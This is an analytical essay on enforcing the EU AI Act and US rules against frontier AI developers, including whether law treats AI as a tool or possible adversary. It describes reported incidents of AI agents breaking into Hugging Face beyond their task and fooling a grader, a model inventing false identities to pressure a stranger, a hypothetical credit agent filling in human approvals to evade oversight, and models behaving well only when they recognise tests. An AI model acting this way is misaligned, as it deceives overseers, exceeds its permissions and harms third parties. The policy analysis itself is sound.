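On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced an order or a fine against either company.

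An investigation would have to deal with the Act's exemptions for research and testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though some lawyers dispute this. Timing is another obstacle. EU law does not normally allow a penalty for conduct that came before the penalty existed, and Article 101, which provides for the fines, has applied only since 2 August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Commission could avoid this problem by examining what the companies did, or failed to do, from August onwards. Answers to its November question about changed practices would be useful evidence for this.

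### What the AI Office can do to a model provider

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. Applied to the Californian developer from the earlier examples, they look like this:

| Power | What the developer might face |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | It has to hand over test results and its internal records on risk |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The AI Office, or independent experts working for it, test the model themselves |
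| Request measures (Article 93) | It has to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; with a turnover of €20 billion, up to €600 million |

The Commission can fine a provider without first using all four. It can do so solely because the provider gives false or incomplete answers or refuses access to its model, as Cornelißen notes. In practice, the first steps may be gentler. Euractiv describes a sequence in which the Commission repeats an unanswered request before fining the company for not replying.

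Article 92 allows an evaluation only if the information already gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Next Web reported in the summer that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of the most capable models, including Anthropic's Mythos. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen.

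#### Whether it can keep a model off the market

The European Commission can act against a dangerous model that is already on sale, despite the common criticism that its AI Office cannot keep such models off the market. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", and a provider that refuses can be fined under Article 101. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, mentioned recalls in September when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, though only for "extreme cases".

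The critics are right about the period before release, since a developer can launch a model without the AI Office's approval. The Commission could perhaps ask a company to hold back an unreleased model, but the Commission would have to know about the danger in time, and Article 93 does not mention that situation. Recalling a model that anybody can download also achieves little, because the copies stay on other people's computers. There is nothing to withdraw when a developer keeps a model to itself, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

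The conditions in Article 93 are oddly uneven. The Commission can demand a new safeguard against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, the article sets no condition beyond the general one that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires more evidence for a request to improve monitoring than for a recall across Europe. A court is unlikely to accept a recall on weaker evidence, so the Commission will probably want an evaluation before either step. The power to order compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk.

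The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers specific steps to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could improve safeguards much sooner than a long dispute over a fine. It also means the provider drafts the terms, as it already does with its own risk tiers.

### Who supervises AI systems

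National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Under Article 74, some sectors keep their existing supervisor. If a bank uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the authority that supervises the bank also supervises the system, unless the member state names another.

The main exception applies to companies that make both the model and the system built on it. The 2024 version gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" a system whose provider had also developed the model, as activemind.legal's *Article 75* shows. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems and extended the rule to companies in the same group, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving its products into a subsidiary. The AI Office also became the only supervisor of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms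 and search engines.

National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company made both the model and the system. The European Union's Omnibus lists four such groups: systems related to products that EU law already regulates, systems for critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions.

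Under the changed rules, if the German firm builds the French retailer's hiring tool on the Californian developer's model, national authorities supervise both the firm and the retailer. If the Californian developer sells the retailer a hiring tool of its own, the AI Office supervises the developer. The French authority still supervises the retailer, because the AI Office can supervise a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group.

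Suppose the French authority then finds that the tool's stop button does not work. It can act against the retailer immediately, but to pursue the developer it must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The retailer could therefore face an authority first, even though it has the least influence over the defect.

Once the AI Office acts on a system, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It cannot search an office in California, where most of the relevant logs would be. A company that ignores its decisions risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, which would be about €2.7 million a day for the developer with a €20 billion turnover.

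The AI Office can also impose the €15 million or 3% fine for breaches that do not carry that fine at national level. If the Californian developer neglects its AI literacy duty for its own hiring tool, the AI Office can fine it up to that ceiling. The German firm faces only the penalty its national law sets for the same failure.

### A credit agent that evades its overseer

Suppose that in 2028 a bank processes loan applications with an agent that a software firm built on the Californian developer's model. A loan officer has to confirm every rejection, but the agent has begun to fill in the confirmation itself, and the bank's auditor finds 200 rejections that no loan officer had seen.

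| Company | Who can question it | Likely questions |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | The national financial supervisor | Did the loan officer have enough time and training? When did the bank suspend the agent? |
| The software firm | Probably the same supervisor | Why could the agent write in that field? Did the firm test for this? |
| The model's developer | The AI Office, for its duties as a model provider | Had its tests shown that the model gets round oversight? |

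The second row includes "probably" because Article 74 assigns the financial supervisor to systems that banks use, but does not specify who supervises an outside firm that makes them. A member state might argue that its general AI authority should supervise the firm. The AI Office is not in charge of the system in either case, since the firm and the developer are separate companies.

The supervisor would start with the software firm's technical documentation and the agent's logs, and could ask for source code if tests and documents were not enough. This evidence might show that the agent made the entries, but not whether the model tends to behave this way. The firm may not know either, since the developer did not have to give it any behavioural test results.

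So the supervisor asks the Californian developer directly. If the supervisor has made all appropriate efforts to get the information and cannot finish its investigation without it, it can turn to the AI Office under Article 75(3), which the Omnibus left unchanged. The AI Office then enforces access and must pass on the relevant information within 30 days, according to the text that DATUREX reproduces. If the supervisor made its request on 3 April 2028, the AI Office would have to pass on the information by 3 May.

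A weakness of this route is that the AI Office supplies what it "considers to be relevant" without having seen the bank's files. It might consider an evaluation that found the model evading monitors in a coding task irrelevant, even when the supervisor needs it. Describing the agent's behaviour in the request, as well as naming documents, would help.

The supervisor could then have the agent taken out of use and seek fines against the bank and the firm, but it could not make the developer retrain the model. The AI Office might not be able to either, because 200 rejections at one bank are too few to amount to a systemic risk. The Office would have a stronger case if supervisors in several countries sent it similar requests.

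If the Californian developer had built the credit agent itself, the AI Office would supervise it for both the model and the agent, and the financial supervisor would still supervise the bank. If the bank had built both, its financial supervisor would supervise the agent, and the AI Office would supervise only the bank's duties as a model provider.

### The draft rules on proceedings

The Omnibus gives the AI Office five years to penalise a breach of the rules for AI systems, counted from the day the breach ends. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under a draft implementing regulation, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five years, up to a limit of ten years from the end of the breach. If a breach ended on 1 March 2028, the AI Office would normally have until 1 March 2033. A qualifying step in February 2033 would restart the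 period, but it could not run past 1 March 2038.

A limit shorter than ten years would reward a company for delaying its answers, and technical evidence about an old model can take years to obtain. Ten years is still a long time for a company to keep records of a model that it may have replaced within months.

The draft would also let a company under investigation see the AI Office's file only through outside advisers, Rijo reports. This protects the secrets of competitors and customers whose documents are in the file. But the company's own engineers may be the only people who could spot a mistake in the AI Office's tests, and they would have to rely on what the advisers are allowed to tell them.

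The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports these rules but asks for stronger protection of third parties that give the Commission information. The institute is concerned that a small software firm could lose its supplier if it reports the developer of the model it depends on. It also wants equal treatment on time limits.

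The draft covers proceedings about AI systems, so it would not govern an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic for failing to assess a model's risks.

### Staff, and the case for central supervision

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people at the end of July, according to The Next Web, an average of nine for each of the four systemic risks in the Code of Practice. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. It is unclear how many of the new staff will test models, so the two figures cannot be added together.

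Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Omnibus now requires "adequate resources", but gives no figure and makes them subject to the EU's budget procedure. It also lets the AI Office recover its costs from operators of AI systems that break the rules, but that money will not fund a team that must be in place before any violation.

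The best argument for central supervision is that few people can judge whether a developer's tests would reveal a model that hides its abilities, and 27 countries would be competing for them. A single supervisor also provides one interpretation of the rules, while national authorities might reach different conclusions about the same model. In the Omnibus, the EU cited "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" and the reach of these systems as its reasons. National authorities were also behind schedule.

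However, a small central office can delay enforcement. A national authority that has found a defect may wait four months to learn whether the AI Office will act. The AI Office is also less able to observe human oversight in the workplace. A financial supervisor that already inspects a bank can see whether its loan officers have time to read the files, which nobody can learn from testing a model.

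The Commission's independence is a further concern. The Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, but the Commission is a political body that also negotiates with the United States, where nearly all the companies concerned are based. President Trump has objected to the Commission's fines on American technology firms, and Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU is again seeking a global agreement on AI. These facts don't show that politics has slowed the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but a separate agency would not face the same suspicion.

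For models, the need for expertise outweighs these objections, provided that the AI Office gets enough staff. It is less clear why only the AI Office should be able to act against the maker of a hiring tool just because that company also trained the model. The EU accepted that existing supervisors know banks, courts and machinery better, and national labour inspectors could make the same argument about recruitment.

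An open letter to EU leaders, signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, calls for the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Being able to verify these claims would help under either arrangement. The letter also urges the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, up to removing a model from the market.

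### The United States

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty covers missing documents, false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. Cal OES receives the reports but cannot fine anyone. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even if they fail to report an incident.

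For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005% of a year's revenue, and the EU's ceiling would be 600 times as high. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit might cost the developer more in lost customers than in penalties. But a company could still rationally decide that delaying a profitable release would cost more than breaking its framework. SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to evaluate a model or withdraw it.

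States have obtained more from OpenAI through other laws. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured conditions on its governance. One lets its safety and security committee halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. This is a stronger check than anything in SB 53, but the committee is part of OpenAI, and its power over releases may not cover a test like the one in July. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of states also wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies to demand safeguards and outside audits, but they were addressing chatbots that encourage users' delusions, not loss of control.

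At the federal level, the White House relies on voluntary commitments. Under the accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what the auditors have to check. The EU's Code also requires outside evaluators, but a signatory that ignores them risks a fine under the Act. Ignoring the accord would mean breaking a promise to the president, which may matter more to some companies than a $1 million penalty.

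*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to about $91 million.

So far, though, it is the US government that has forced a leading model off the market, through its export-control order to Anthropic in June 2026. It did so without the evaluation or structured dialogue that would probably come before a recall in the EU.

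## Whether the law treats AI as a tool or as a possible adversary

The oversight rules for high-risk systems assume a product that can fail, while the rules for model developers also account for the possibility that a model works against the people in charge of it. Authorities investigating an incident face a similar choice, because they have to decide whether to start with the company's decisions or the model's behaviour. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) urges those looking into the Hugging Face attack to start with the company. It lists the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida among them.

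### A product with no aims of its own

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses malfunctions and overseers who trust the output too much, but not a system that tries to avoid oversight.

The treatment of AI as a tool comes from EU law on machines. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to first remove dangers through design as far as possible, then guard against those that remain, and finally inform users about the rest. Article 9 of the AI Act follows the same order. The directive also requires most machines to have an emergency stop, and it covers machines, such as dough mixers, that can injure people but will not disable their own stop buttons.

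The other origin is a set of ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019. Their first requirement is human agency and oversight, which recital 27 of the Act summarises as AI systems being "developed and used as a tool that serves people". The guidelines describe three arrangements, in which a person takes part in each decision, monitors the system as it runs, or decides whether to use it at all, but none of them deals with a system that hides what it is doing.

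Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", and recital 12 adds that these objectives may differ from the system's intended purpose. For example, a hiring tool trained on old decisions may in effect predict whom managers used to hire rather than who would do the job well. Legislators therefore foresaw that a system could pursue an objective its provider never intended, but they treated this as a flaw that people can find and correct.

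### A model that may work against its developer

The Code of Practice names deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking as possible sources of loss of control. These ideas are older than today's language models. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect that goal from change, keep itself running and gather resources, because all of these help it reach the goal. Later researchers added deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under testing and causes harm once it has enough power. The arguments were theoretical at first, and experiments such as Palisade's came much later.

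Some developers turned the theory into procedures through their safety policies, promising to test for abilities that could help a model "undermine human control", a phrase that Stix and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind. SB 53 then required large developers to have such policies, and it counts a model deceiving its developer as a possible critical safety incident.

The Code has similar origins. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of its safety chapter, also chairs the International AI Safety Report. As Barrett and colleagues explain, that report distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The French recruiter who approves rankings without reading them is a passive case. Article 14 was written with such people in mind, while the Code mostly addresses active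 cases.

Its security rules go furthest in treating AI as a possible adversary. The glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", so the same entry covers models, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. By contrast, the only attackers mentioned in Article 15 of the AI Act are "unauthorised third parties".

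Even so, the Code does not consistently treat AI as a possible adversary. Its list of a model's possible tendencies puts "power-seeking" in quotation marks and includes discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, which any product might have. But the list also includes "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have, and nobody would judge an ordinary tool by those duties.

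### What each assumption changes

| Question | If AI is a tool | If AI may be an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement is in doubt? | The overseer's, because people over-trust machines | The model's too, including its account of its own work |
| What do the logs prove? | What the system did | What the system did, if it could not alter them |
| What should tests look for? | Errors in the intended use | Hidden abilities and unexpected behaviour as well |
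| What happens after a failure? | Someone repairs the fault and resumes | Someone also asks what the model might try next |

The law can treat the same model as both a tool and a possible adversary. Suppose the German firm builds its hiring agent on the Californian developer's model. The developer has signed the Code, so it has to guard against the model copying itself out of storage. The retailer receives instructions on accuracy and known risks, and trains its recruiter not to trust the ranking too much. The recruiter may then rely on the agent's own summary of which applicants it contacted, even though the developer has to allow for the model deceiving its testers.

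A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety if the model is treated as a possible adversary. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would sabotage one session in 100, and a 90% chance that it never would. It runs 500 tests and finds no sabotage. If the model behaves the same in tests as in real use, a sabotaging model would pass all 500 only about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500), so the developer can lower its estimate to less than 0.1%. But if a sabotaging model would recognise 95% of the tests and behave well in those, only the other 25 provide evidence. It would pass those about 78% of the time (0.99^25), so the estimate falls only to about 8%.

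The Code (Samwald and colleagues) partly accounts for this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and requiring providers to describe the limits of their safeguards. It gives the example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. A better score after retraining could therefore mean either that the model behaves better or that its bad behaviour is harder to detect, as was the case for Mythos 5.1. For a credit-scoring formula, a better score on a well-designed test means the formula has improved.

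### The case against the adversarial view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against the adversarial view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty about the asteroid, but no measurement could resolve the uncertainty about nuclear war.

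Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that organisations would not trust an AI system with important work if it misbehaved on simpler tasks. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and think developers have advantages in solving it because they can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to catch it. They also argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses and concentrated power matter far more than a machine takeover.

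The dispute is partly about language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called the account dangerously misleading, and Marcus (2026) agreed in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth did not deny that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, or that developers needed to test and isolate them much better.

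Nguyen and colleagues object on grounds of accountability. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that the word "rogue" helps a company present a management failure as something nobody could have foreseen. They count 64 days from the first warning signs at OpenAI to the discovery of the last running copy. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held accountable. Lawfare applies historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to warnings about AI that also serve as advertising, though it does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack.

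The objection about careless engineering seems to me the strongest of these, and events have partly undermined the argument about adoption.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This matters because their earlier argument relied on early trials to weed out bad systems, and the damage happened during one such trial, ExploitGym.

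Kapoor and Narayanan have not adopted the opposing view. They point out that the agents' conduct was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They also expect further investment in controlling agents to achieve more than further investment in aligning them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their 2025 essay, disputes that control without alignment is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that control is unsolved and has to improve as models do, so the disagreement is largely about whether it can improve fast enough.

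### Guarding against conduct without proving intent

Much of the Code guards against harmful model behaviour without assuming that the model intends harm, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without accusing either clerk of planning a theft. It defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", so a provider can test for it without knowing whether a model has intentions. This answers most of the complaint that such intentions are unproven, but it makes the definition very broad, since it also covers a chatbot that regularly invents court cases.

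Stix and colleagues give another reason not to wait for an answer about intent. They expect that "pure malfunctions" could still cause a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment. They advise restricting what a system can access and what it has permission to do, which helps whether the cause is intent or malfunction.

SB 53 makes intent relevant again because its definition of catastrophic risk includes acts that would be crimes such as murder or theft if a human had committed them. In California, murder ordinarily requires malice, and theft requires an intent to steal. A court would have to either infer something like a state of mind from the model's behaviour or ignore the mental element. The second approach is more practical, but the statute does not specify which one applies.

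The same clause describes the model as if it were a criminal, but it applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it also treats the model like a dangerous machine that needs supervision.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate treats AI as both a tool and a possible adversary within a single definition. Its loss-of-control scenarios include a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" and one that simply operates beyond the scope its designers intended. An agency could count both kinds of incident, but it would need different experts to investigate them.

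### The incidents of 2026 under both readings

*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the view of Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, that "the model here was doing what it was asked." Stamos's description fits the order to find a working attack, but nobody asked the agents to fool a grader or break into another company, and their reasoning shows they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

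OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames both the models and the safeguards. The company promises stricter alignment requirements and better isolation. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for still seeing the problem as mostly prosaic.

The best evidence that the attack was a failure of containment is Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion that known control methods would have prevented it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents could have carried it out without a network connection. The best evidence for treating the agents as adversaries is that the early July repair, a sensible response to a faulty product, did not stop them for long. If the company had treated them as it would a dishonest employee, it would have asked what they were trying to reach before giving them access again.

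An investigator therefore needs to know who let the run continue on 27 June, which matters more for liability, and why the agents kept looking for ways out, which matters more for judging whether the next repair will work.

The British test similarly involved both human error and behavior more like an adversary's. The institute's mistakes were faulty instructions and an open internet connection, but the model also invented false identities to pressure a stranger, which a tool that merely malfunctions does not do. This deception falls outside the fourth kind of critical safety incident in SB 53 because the stranger was not the model's developer, but it fits the Code's definition, which covers causing false beliefs in anyone.

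An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a real form instead of a practice copy, which can be explained without assuming the model was an adversary. A rule written only for scheming models would not cover that case. Better separation between the practice site and the real one would probably have prevented it.
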